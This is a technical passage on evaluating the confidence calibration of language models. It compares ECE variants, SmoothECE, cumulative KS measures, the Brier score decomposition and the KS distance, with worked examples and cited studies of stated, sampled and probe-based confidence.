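On simulated versions of ten real image classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about a third smaller than the debiased estimator's. When the simulated models were perfectly calibrated, the debiased estimator had the smaller bias. The better choice depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. Both did better than the standard equal-width estimate.

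In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used the sweep for all calibration measurements of 30 open-weight language models, on the grounds that ordinary ECE is sensitive to binning. They took their scores from the models' token probabilities, for which the assumption is easier to defend. They found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made calibration significantly worse.

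### Smoothing instead of binning

Even without the hard edges of bins, a tiny change in scores can make the true ECE jump. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If the score of each correct answer goes up by 0.001 and the score of each wrong answer goes down by 0.001, ECE rises to 0.499, because every answer with a score of 0.501 is now correct and every answer with a score of 0.499 is wrong.

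Błasiok and Nakkiran remove the jump by spreading each answer over nearby scores. SmoothECE replaces the bins with a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$ around each answer, folded back at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls off the scale:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

A wider curve lets errors that are farther apart cancel, so the value falls as $\sigma$ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the one width at which the value equals $\sigma$, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a width.

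With this choice, SmoothECE is always at least half the distance to calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance, a guarantee that binned ECE lacks. The distance to calibration is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated.

For the four-score example, SmoothECE is about 0.070, much closer to 0.065 than to 0.125. The scores 0.80 and 0.85 are close together and wrong in opposite directions, so smoothing lets most of the smaller error cancel. This is right as a measure of distance from calibration, because lowering 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.70 to 0.55, and giving the other 700 answers a score of 0.779, would calibrate the model with an average change of only 0.065. However, those changes would also give the same score to a group that is right 65% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. An evaluator who cares about that difference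 should use a bin for each score, as Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest when scores take few values.

Nakkiran and colleagues used SmoothECE for their experiments on language models but fixed the width at 0.05. This makes the results easier to compare with those from bins 0.05 wide, but slightly weakens the guarantee. At that width, SmoothECE for the example is about 0.076.

### Putting an interval around the estimate

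A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate would vary with a different sample of questions. The evaluator draws a new set of answers from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates ECE. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Bootstrap intervals for ECE tend to be too high because the original sample already contains chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, and each redrawn sample adds new ones. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in tests of eight families of language models on multiple-choice questions in many languages. For the model Aya, the average ECE over 14 languages other than English was 26.77%, barely above the lower end of its bootstrap interval, which ran from 26.74% to 29.06%. LLaMA3's ECE in English was 4.6%, with an interval from 3.9% to 8.8%.

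The top of such an interval is therefore not a likely value of the true ECE, which is more likely to be below the estimate than above it. A standard correction reflects the interval around the estimate, which for Aya would give roughly 24.5% to 26.8%. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) avoids resampling and builds an interval for the squared error from the debiased estimator. With enough data, this interval contains the true value at the stated rate. Ordinary bootstrapping also treats answers as independent, so its intervals can be too narrow when, for example, ten questions are about the same passage.

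### How many bins a sample can support

Miscalibration can cancel out within bins if there are too few of them, and can be hard to distinguish from noise if there are too many. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates where the limit lies for a related problem. He considers forecasts that give a probability distribution for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each forecast, the tester records what share of the predicted distribution lies at or below the value that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so equal-width bins should receive about equal numbers of them.

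Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference between the actual spread and an even one, and let $R$ be the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate that the tester will accept. Of all possible tests, the best one can still meet that target with at most

$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n^2\,\varepsilon^4}{8\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(1 - R/2)\big]^2} \right\rfloor$$

bins, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. In Kipnis's example there are $n = 5{,}000$ forecasts, and their miscalibration forms a wave with 50 cycles between 0 and 1, for which $\varepsilon$ is about 0.127. With $R = 0.1$, the formula gives 303 bins. With only 50 bins, each would contain one full cycle of the wave and the miscalibration would vanish completely. Well beyond 303 bins, the test loses power again.

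The limit depends heavily on the sample size. With 1,000 forecasts and the same miscalibration, the limit drops from 303 bins to 12. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, the limit would be only seven bins even with 5,000 forecasts.

These numbers apply to ECE for right and wrong answers only by analogy. Kipnis's test compares the number of outcomes in each bin with an even spread, whereas ECE compares each bin's share of correct answers with its average score. The noise is different, so the constants in the formula would be too. A language model's stated scores also rarely take close to 303 different values. Evaluators can still follow the same principle and use the finest bins that leave a good chance of detecting an error of the size that matters.

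### Adding up the differences

Cumulative measures avoid the choice of bins by keeping a running total. Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, start from the definition of perfect calibration, $P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c$. Multiplying both sides by the probability of the score $c$ gives

$$P(Y=1,\, C=c) = c\,P(C=c)$$

The left side is the share of all answers that have score $c$ and are correct, and the right side is the share that should be correct. If the two agree at every score, they also agree when added up over all scores to some limit $t$. The KS calibration error is the largest disagreement between the totals:

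$$\text{KS calibration error} = \max_t \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,c_i \le t} (y_i - c_i)\right|$$

For the example, the totals are as follows.

| Scores up to | Correct answers implied | Correct answers found | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 45 | −0.005 |
| 0.70 | 190 | 155 | −0.035 |
| 0.80 | 510 | 415 | −0.095 |
| 0.85 | 765 | 700 | −0.065 |

The largest difference is 95 answers out of 1,000, so the KS calibration error is 0.095.

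The last running difference is accuracy minus mean confidence, so the KS calibration error is at least the absolute value of that gap, here 0.065, and by the triangle inequality at most the ECE, here 0.125. Gupta and colleagues point out that it equals the ECE when a model is overconfident at every score or underconfident at every score, which they consider the usual case for the top predictions of neural networks. They report a KS calibration error of 5.5% for a substantially overconfident image classifier with 92.4% accuracy.

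The KS calibration error is easy to confuse with the KS distance between correct and incorrect answers. Both compare running totals, as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does, but the first measures calibration, where 0 is the best possible result, and the second measures separation, where 0 is the worst. A calibrated model that gives every answer the same score gets 0 on both.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the same maximum ECCE-MAD and add a second measure, the range between the highest and lowest running difference, including the starting value of 0. In the example, the highest is 0 and the lowest is −0.095, so the range is also 0.095. The range equals the largest total miscalibration over any unbroken stretch of scores. It is larger than the maximum when the running difference takes both positive and negative values. If the running difference climbs to 0.05 and then falls to −0.05, the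 maximum is 0.05 and the range is 0.10.

They also derive how large these measures should be by chance. The standard deviation of the final running difference under perfect calibration is

$$\sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(1-c_i)}$$

In large samples with distinct scores, the expected maximum is about $1.25\,\sigma_n$ and the expected range about $1.60\,\sigma_n$. In the example, $\sigma_n$ is 0.013, so a calibrated model would have a KS calibration error of about 0.016 on average, compared with the 0.095 observed. For a calibrated model whose scores are all close to 0.7, the expected error is about 0.018 with 1,000 answers and 0.057 with 100, roughly half the expected ECE with ten bins. This expected KS error does not depend on any choice by the evaluator.

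Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend cumulative measures as standard practice, partly because an analyst can't tune them to get a better result. This is true, but errors in opposite directions still cancel. If a model alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence along the scale, its running total keeps returning towards zero, and the maximum stays small even when the individual gaps are large. The measures work best when a model errs in the same direction over a long stretch of scores.

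Tied scores need the same care here as in equal-count bins. The derivation assumes that no two scores are equal, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues break ties at random. If a program updated the running difference after each answer, and the 140 wrong answers with a score of 0.80 came before the 260 correct ones, the difference would reach −0.147 before rising to −0.095. For stated confidence, it is safer to read the running difference only after the last answer with each score, as in the table.

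### When the choice of bins changes little

Many comparisons hold for any reasonable choice of bins. Using ten bins, Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in other languages. When they recalculated ECE for LLaMA3 and Aya with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, both models were substantially worse calibrated outside English every time. With ten or more bins, LLaMA3's ECE in other languages stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and Aya's between 26.8% and 28.3%.

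Finite-sample bias doesn't undermine the LLaMA3 result either. With 1,000 questions per language, ten bins and LLaMA3's accuracy in English, a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of up to about 3.9% by chance. Much of the 4.6% measured in English may be noise, but the gaps in other languages are mostly too large to be due to chance. Correcting for chance would probably widen the difference between the languages.

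Smaller differences are less reliable. Qwen3's ECE was 12.1% in English and 13.7% in other languages. That 1.6-point difference is about as large as the 1.5-point change in Aya's ECE when the number of bins changed. The bootstrap intervals for English and other languages overlap for Qwen3 and for two of the other seven models.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compares binned ECE with a smoothed version that has no jumps. The two stayed close in initial experiments on image classifiers, and the paper suggests that the theoretical defects of ECE may be avoidable in practice. This is reassuring for scores that vary continuously, but less so for stated confidence, which is often a round number.

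Bias also distorts a ranking of models less than it distorts the individual ECE estimates, because models tested on the same questions often share much of it. Using the same answers twice usually makes an ECE estimate too high, but Berta and colleagues found that estimators that did this ranked binary classifiers by ECE better than their own method did.

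## Why a low calibration error does not show separation

Suppose the model in the example of 1,000 answers gave the same answers but assigned each one a confidence of 0.70. It would still get 700 right, so its confidence would match its accuracy exactly and ECE would be 0. The model's own four scores have an ECE of 0.125, so the constant score is better by this measure. But the constant score is the same for the 700 correct answers and the 300 incorrect ones, so a reviewer using it to look for errors could only pick answers at random.

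Finer bins, smoothing or more data wouldn't help here, because the constant's true ECE is 0. Weather forecasters have long known about this problem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the overall frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it, but that few people would call it informative. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the same warning about language models that report their average accuracy on a dataset as their confidence on every question.

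The converse is just as easy to construct. Halving the model's scores turns them into 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.425, all far below the accuracy of their groups:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.1(0.20) + 0.2(0.20) + 0.4(0.25) + 0.3(0.525) = 0.3175$$

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which hasn't changed, so it stays at 0.72. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.50, the same as random guessing.

Real models show the same combination. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models with a high ECE despite strong separation, and describes confidence that falls toward zero where accuracy is low and jumps to almost one above a certain accuracy. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies a model that fills in a text over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. In one run, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.415 while confidence better separated the tokens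 that ended up correct from those that ended up wrong. Average confidence at the end was 0.877 for the correct tokens and 0.819 for the wrong ones, so the separation was still modest.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score responds to both calibration and separation:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which make the difference between calibration and separation exact. His derivation was long, but Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe reach the same result in a few lines in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*.

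Group the answers by score. Let group $k$ have $n_k$ answers, all with score $c_k$, of which a share $a_k$ are correct. The mean squared error in the group is

$$a_k(1-c_k)^2 + (1-a_k)c_k^2 = (c_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$$

The term $(c_k-a_k)^2$ is the squared calibration gap. The term $a_k(1-a_k)$ is the variance of the labels within the group, which remains even if the score equals the accuracy. Over all answers, the variance of the labels is $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. It equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them, so

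$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1-a_k) = \pi(1-\pi) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\pi)^2$$

Averaging the group errors and substituting gives Murphy's decomposition:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is high when answers with some scores are nearly always right and answers with other scores are often wrong. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy, not its confidence scores.

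| Score | Share of answers | Accuracy | Squared gap from score | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.01675 | 0.0305 |

With an uncertainty of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, the Brier score is 0.01675 − 0.0305 + 0.21 = 0.19625.

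Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability and resolution are also differences between Brier scores. Replacing each of the four confidence scores with the accuracy of its group lowers the Brier score to 0.1795. The reliability term is 0.01675, the amount by which the original confidence scores do worse than these corrected ones. A constant confidence of 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.21, which is 0.0305 worse than the corrected scores, and this difference is the resolution. Resolution is therefore the most that the confidence scores could improve on a constant after recalibration.

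ECE does not measure resolution. It compares each group's accuracy $a_k$ with its score $c_k$, while resolution compares $a_k$ with the base rate. An ECE of 0 requires only that $a_k = c_k$ in every group, which can happen whether every group has an accuracy of 0.70 or half the groups are always right and the rest always wrong.

| Scores | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
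| The model's own | 0.125 | 0.0168 | 0.0305 | 0.1963 |
| Constant 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| The model's own, halved | 0.3175 | 0.1197 | 0.0305 | 0.2992 |
| Corrected to group accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.0305 | 0.1795 |

The Brier score correctly ranks the constant below the model's own scores, but ranks it well above the halved scores. Bröcker extends Murphy's decomposition to every strictly proper scoring rule (one that a forecaster can optimise only by giving the true probabilities) and points out that one forecast's poor reliability can outweigh another's poor resolution. A Brier score alone doesn't show whether poor reliability or poor resolution caused a bad result, so evaluators need to report the components.

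Unlike separation, resolution does not depend on whether higher scores go with higher accuracy. If the model reversed its scale, giving its highest scores to the least accurate group, resolution would still be 0.0305, but AUROC would drop below 0.50.

Binning can also lower resolution. If 0.80 and 0.85 share a bin, resolution falls by half to 0.0151, because the bin averages the two groups' accuracies. The three parts then add up to 0.2010 instead of 0.19625. Stephenson and colleagues trace such mismatches to two further terms, the variance of the scores within each bin and their covariance with the labels. Published decompositions based on bins therefore often don't add up exactly.

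### Stated and sampled confidence in five Qwen2.5 models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied the decomposition to several kinds of confidence score. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and the rules for judging them before they had results. They tested five open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the 7-billion-parameter model both before and after instruction tuning. Each model answered six sets of 500 questions, making 30 combinations of model and question set. Three sets tested factual recall, using PopQA questions about well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and the harder SimpleQA. The other three contained mathematics problems from GSM8K, the easier levels of MATH, and the harder levels of MATH.

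For stated confidence, the models chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted each label to a fixed probability. For sampled confidence, they measured agreement among ten answers to the same question. The third score came from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations from before the model answers. The researchers trained it to predict whether the ten sampled answers would disagree. They used 60% of each question set for training, 20% for recalibrating the scores and 20% for the final test.

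The researchers had predicted that sampled confidence would be the best calibrated, followed by the probe and then stated confidence, but the results did not follow this order. On all available test questions, ECE was 0.043 for sampled confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and the interval for the difference between best and worst included zero. These figures cover different sets of questions, since 2,451 questions had a usable sampled score and only 1,166 had a usable stated one. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had all three scores, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

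| Score | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampled confidence | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE and sampled confidence the highest, about twice as large. But sampled confidence has the best resolution, at 0.0637, and stated confidence the worst, at 0.0316. Compared with stated confidence, sampled confidence is 0.006 worse on reliability and 0.032 better on resolution, so it has the best Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues say stated confidence has a low ECE because it is nearly constant. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration.

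Recalibration can lower the ECE of almost any score, so a low ECE after recalibration is weak evidence that the score separates correct from incorrect answers. For example, recalibration would turn a constant confidence of 0.95 into a constant close to the base rate of correct answers, which would lower the ECE even though a constant score cannot distinguish them from incorrect ones.

The measured resolution of stated confidence may even overstate how well it separates correct from incorrect answers. Before recalibration, stated confidence and the probe's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.086. After separate recalibration for each combination of model and question set, it was 0.83, which the researchers attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. Those differences also raise pooled resolution. For example, a score that gave every GSM8K answer one value and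 every SimpleQA answer a lower one would have some resolution overall but none within either set.

Chance inflates resolution as it inflates ECE, but not by enough to explain the difference. With ten bins and 842 answers, a score unrelated to correctness would have an expected resolution of about 0.002. The exact two-to-one ratio is less certain because the table has no confidence intervals. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate sampling variances for all three parts, which evaluators could use to calculate these intervals.

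The study also tested whether stated confidence is consistent across formats. The models used the five labels in one format, gave a number from 0 to 100 in another, and chose between answering and passing in a third. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

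| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. On those same questions the models chose not to answer 26.8% of the time, although under these rules answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A high correlation is hard to reach when most scores are near the top of the scale and the format has only two outcomes, but neither fact explains a negative correlation. The table for the 842 questions covers only confidence stated in the label format, and another format could give quite different figures.

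All the models are small and belong to one family. Each combination contributed only 100 test questions, and just ten of the 30 combinations had all three scores. The comparison leaves out the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning because it used essentially two of the five labels. Grading was less of a concern, since people who checked 200 graded answers disagreed with five grades, all for correct mathematical answers that the program had rejected. The study is good evidence that ECE and resolution can rank scores in opposite orders, but much weaker evidence about how stated confidence compares with sampled confidence in current frontier models.

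### Training a model to be calibrated

Developers can also lower ECE by rewarding calibration during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that earned high rewards. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined a method called RLCR, which gives an answer with label $y$ and stated confidence $c$ the reward

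$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. Since the Brier score improves with resolution, a model that learned to give its wrong answers lower confidence would receive a higher reward than one whose confidence only matched its average accuracy.

In training, the models mostly learned to match their average confidence to their average accuracy. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with RLCR and two related methods, CoCA and DCPO. ECE fell from 23.8–25.8% to 7.8–14.2%, but AUROC also fell with all three methods, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

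Their explanation starts with the scores the model gives before this training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 0.5, and incorrect answers received high scores too. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If the model chooses confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $\eta_i$ is the internal quantity that training adjusts to make that value more or less likely, then the expected reward $J$ satisfies

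$$\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}\right| \le \pi_i\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest expected reward of any confidence value. A model that states 0.20 once in a thousand answers thus gets at most a thousandth of $\Delta$ as a push towards using it more. With eight attempts at each question, the models produced fewer than 5.3 different scores on average. They could lower ECE by moving from one common high score to another, without learning which answers deserved a low one.

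On test questions from eight mathematics benchmarks, RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 and lowered average ECE from 34% to 14%. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. The reward therefore doesn't generally damage separation, and the decline during training needs another explanation. One possibility is that training discarded questions on which all eight attempts were right or all were wrong, leaving questions of medium difficulty, on which correct and incorrect answers are harder to tell apart.

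On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the confidence scores of a model trained with DCPO were little better than a constant score. The model was right 83.5% of the time and had an ECE of 2.3%, but its AUROC was 0.59. Its Brier score was 0.133, while a constant confidence of 83.5% would have scored 0.138. A second version, which had an extra stage of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, had a higher AUROC of 0.76, but its ECE was 13.6% and its Brier score 0.165. Choosing between the two by ECE or Brier score would therefore have favored the version with weaker separation.

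Wang and colleagues designed that extra stage, CalibSFT, to spread the scores out. The model trains on its own earlier answers, with equal numbers of examples at each confidence value and higher target values for correct answers. After this stage, RLCR training reached an AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of 8.6% on the mathematics benchmarks. This fits the explanation that crowded scores limit separation, but CalibSFT also teaches the model which of its answers were right, so the result can't be attributed to spreading the scores alone.

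Another comparison suggests that the number of different scores matters less than where they lie. The model fine-tuned without equal numbers of examples put about three quarters of its scores at the extremes of the scale and effectively used only three values, compared with 30 for the balanced version. But its AUROC before any reinforcement learning was slightly higher, at 0.82 versus 0.80. A model can separate correct from incorrect answers with very few scores if some are low and it gives those to wrong answers.

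### Which property matters more?

Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or separation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every model's results to include a calibration score, and they call ranking measures such as AUROC "less interpretable and less useful for deployment". They note that a model could inflate all its scores by the same amount without changing its AUROC. Users and other programs usually see only the text a model writes, so a stated confidence of 90% is useful to them only if about 90% of such answers are correct. They concede that a model can push ECE towards zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, and note that the Brier score, as a proper scoring rule, doesn't have this weakness.

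Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, chose a measure that depends only on the order of the confidence scores. They sort the answers by confidence, calculate the error rate among the most confident 1, 2, 3 and so on up to all of them, and average these rates. They chose it because they want to know how well a model can withhold its doubtful answers, and a constant score can't identify those answers even when its ECE is 0.

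The main argument for putting separation first is that poor calibration can be repaired later. An evaluator with labelled answers held out from training can replace each score with the accuracy measured at that score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that this kind of recalibration can improve only the reliability term. If the correction never reverses the order of two scores, any cut-off on the new scores accepts the same answers as some cut-off on the old ones. The correction therefore adds no new trade-offs between accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and it changes AUROC only if it merges scores into ties.

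Corrections that do change the order of scores can help when accuracy falls as confidence rises, by putting the groups in the right order. Even these can't increase resolution, since Bröcker shows that no function of a score has more resolution than the score itself. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate what is lost with two equally common kinds of case, in which the event happens 90% and 10% of the time. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce that to 0.09, but nobody can tell from a score of 0.5 which kind of case it belongs to.

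The earlier example of checking costs supports both sides. A wrong answer costs $10 and a check costs $2.50, so the user checks every answer whose confidence score implies a risk of error above 0.25.

| Scores | Answers checked | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.70 | 1,000 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| The model's own, halved | 1,000 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
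| The model's own | 300 | $750 | $1,550 | $2,300 |
| Corrected to group accuracy | 700 | $1,750 | $150 | $1,900 |

The halved scores separate correct from incorrect answers far better than the constant does, but a user who uses them uncorrected saves nothing, which supports Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Correcting the halved scores produces the scores in the last row and saves $600, which no correction of the constant can do.

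An evaluator who has labelled answers should therefore choose the score that best separates correct from incorrect answers, then recalibrate it. Recalibration depends on the labelled answers resembling those the model will give in use. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39 points lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on MATH-500, while mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. A correction fitted to MATH-500 would probably leave the model badly overconfident on MinervaMath. People who read a model's stated confidence without any correction need scores that are already calibrated and also separate correct from incorrect answers.

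## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between correct and incorrect answers

An evaluator who wants the score that best separates correct from incorrect answers needs a number for separation. Resolution is one option, but a value such as 0.0305 means little on its own. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores:

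$$D = \max_t \lvert F_0(t) - F_1(t) \rvert$$

As before, $F_0$ describes the incorrect answers and $F_1$ the correct ones. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if every answer in one group scores higher than every answer in the other. Hand and Krzanowski (2011), in *A test to compare KS statistics*, trace the idea to Kolmogorov, who compared a sample with a theoretical distribution in 1933, and Smirnov, who extended the comparison to two samples in 1939.

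For the example of 1,000 answers, the calculation takes four lines.

| Scores up to | Incorrect answers | Share of 300 | Correct answers | Share of 700 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55 | 0.183 | 45 | 0.064 | 0.119 |
| 0.70 | 145 | 0.483 | 155 | 0.221 | 0.262 |
| 0.80 | 285 | 0.950 | 415 | 0.593 | 0.357 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 1.000 | 700 | 1.000 | 0 |

The KS distance is 0.357. Scores up to and including 0.80 cover 95% of the incorrect answers but only 59% of the correct ones. The gap between these cumulative shares always returns to 0 at the highest score, where both reach 100%. The KS calibration error of Gupta and colleagues measures calibration, not separation.

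*Semantic Volume* (2025) uses the KS distance to compare uncertainty scores for correct and hallucinated answers to TriviaQA questions. Log probabilities and the entropy of the last token separated the two groups poorly, while three scores based on several sampled answers did better.

### The best single threshold

Suppose a user accepts every answer with a score above $t$ and rejects the rest. The user accepts a share $1 - F_1(t)$ of the correct answers and a share $1 - F_0(t)$ of the incorrect ones. The difference between these shares is

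$$J(t) = \big(1 - F_1(t)\big) - \big(1 - F_0(t)\big) = F_0(t) - F_1(t)$$

This is the gap in the last column of the table. If incorrect answers tend to have lower scores, the KS distance is the largest difference any threshold can produce between the share of correct answers and the share of incorrect answers it accepts. In the example, the best threshold accepts only the answers with a score of 0.85. It accepts 285 of the 700 correct answers (0.407) and 15 of the 300 incorrect ones (0.05), a difference of 0.357.

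Medical statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) interprets it using random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The threshold at 0.85 accepts the correct answer and rejects the incorrect one in 38.7% of pairs, and does the opposite in 3.0%. The difference is $J$, again 0.357.

The same number can be read from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls.

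| Accept scores of at least | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Height above diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.407 | 0.357 |
| 0.80 | 0.517 | 0.779 | 0.262 |
| 0.70 | 0.817 | 0.936 | 0.119 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

A user who accepted answers at random would accept equal shares of the correct and incorrect answers, which is a point on the diagonal of the ROC plot. The vertical distance from the diagonal to the ROC curve is Youden's index, and the largest such distance is the KS distance. Hand and Krzanowski add the condition that the curve lies above the diagonal.

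### An old measure in credit scoring

Banks have long used the KS distance to check how well credit scores separate borrowers who will repay from those who will default. Under the Basel II international banking rules, banks could base their capital requirements on their own estimates of default risk, but they had to show supervisors that their rating systems worked. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* (Tasche, 2006) reviewed measures of this separation, which bankers call "discriminatory power". One of them is the lowest error rate that a threshold can reach when half of the borrowers default, which equals $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}D$ if defaulters tend to have lower scores. If the example had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, with the same score distributions, even the best threshold would misclassify 32% of them.

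Loan data help show what counts as a large KS distance. Hand and Krzanowski report a scorecard for predicting which borrowers would fall at least three months behind on payments. Its KS distance was 0.378 on a sample of the training data and 0.304 on a sample of new customers. The 0.357 in the example would be unremarkable for such a scorecard.

In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), Tasche covers the KS distance through the Pietra index, which is proportional to it. He prefers AUROC and a rescaled version of it, $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, mainly because banks can easily calculate confidence intervals for them. He also says that no general minimum value of AUROC or the Pietra index can show that a rating system separates borrowers well enough. No general minimum works for confidence scores either, because how much separation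 users need depends on how they use the answers.

### The formula for calibrated scores

If a score is calibrated, its KS distance depends only on the base rate and on how far the scores lie from it. Let $f(c)$ be the share of all answers with score $c$, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. A share $c$ of the answers with score $c$ are correct, so this score accounts for $c\,f(c)/\pi$ of all correct answers and $(1-c)\,f(c)/(1-\pi)$ of all incorrect ones. Tasche derives the equivalent expressions for borrowers from Bayes' formula. Their difference is

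$$\frac{(1-c)\,f(c)}{1-\pi} - \frac{c\,f(c)}{\pi} = \frac{(\pi - c)\,f(c)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Adding these differences over all scores up to $t$ gives $F_0(t) - F_1(t)$. Scores below the base rate increase the sum and scores above it decrease the sum, so the gap peaks at the base rate. Calibrated scores also have a mean of $\pi$, which means that the total distance of the lower scores from $\pi$ equals that of the higher ones. The sum at the peak therefore contains half of the mean distance:

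$$D = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert C - \pi \rvert}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

To check this on the example, replace each of the four scores with the accuracy of its group: 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95. Their distances from 0.70 are 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, and the weighted mean is

$$0.1(0.25) + 0.2(0.15) + 0.4(0.05) + 0.3(0.25) = 0.15$$

The denominator is $2 \times 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.42$, and $0.15/0.42 = 0.357$, as before.

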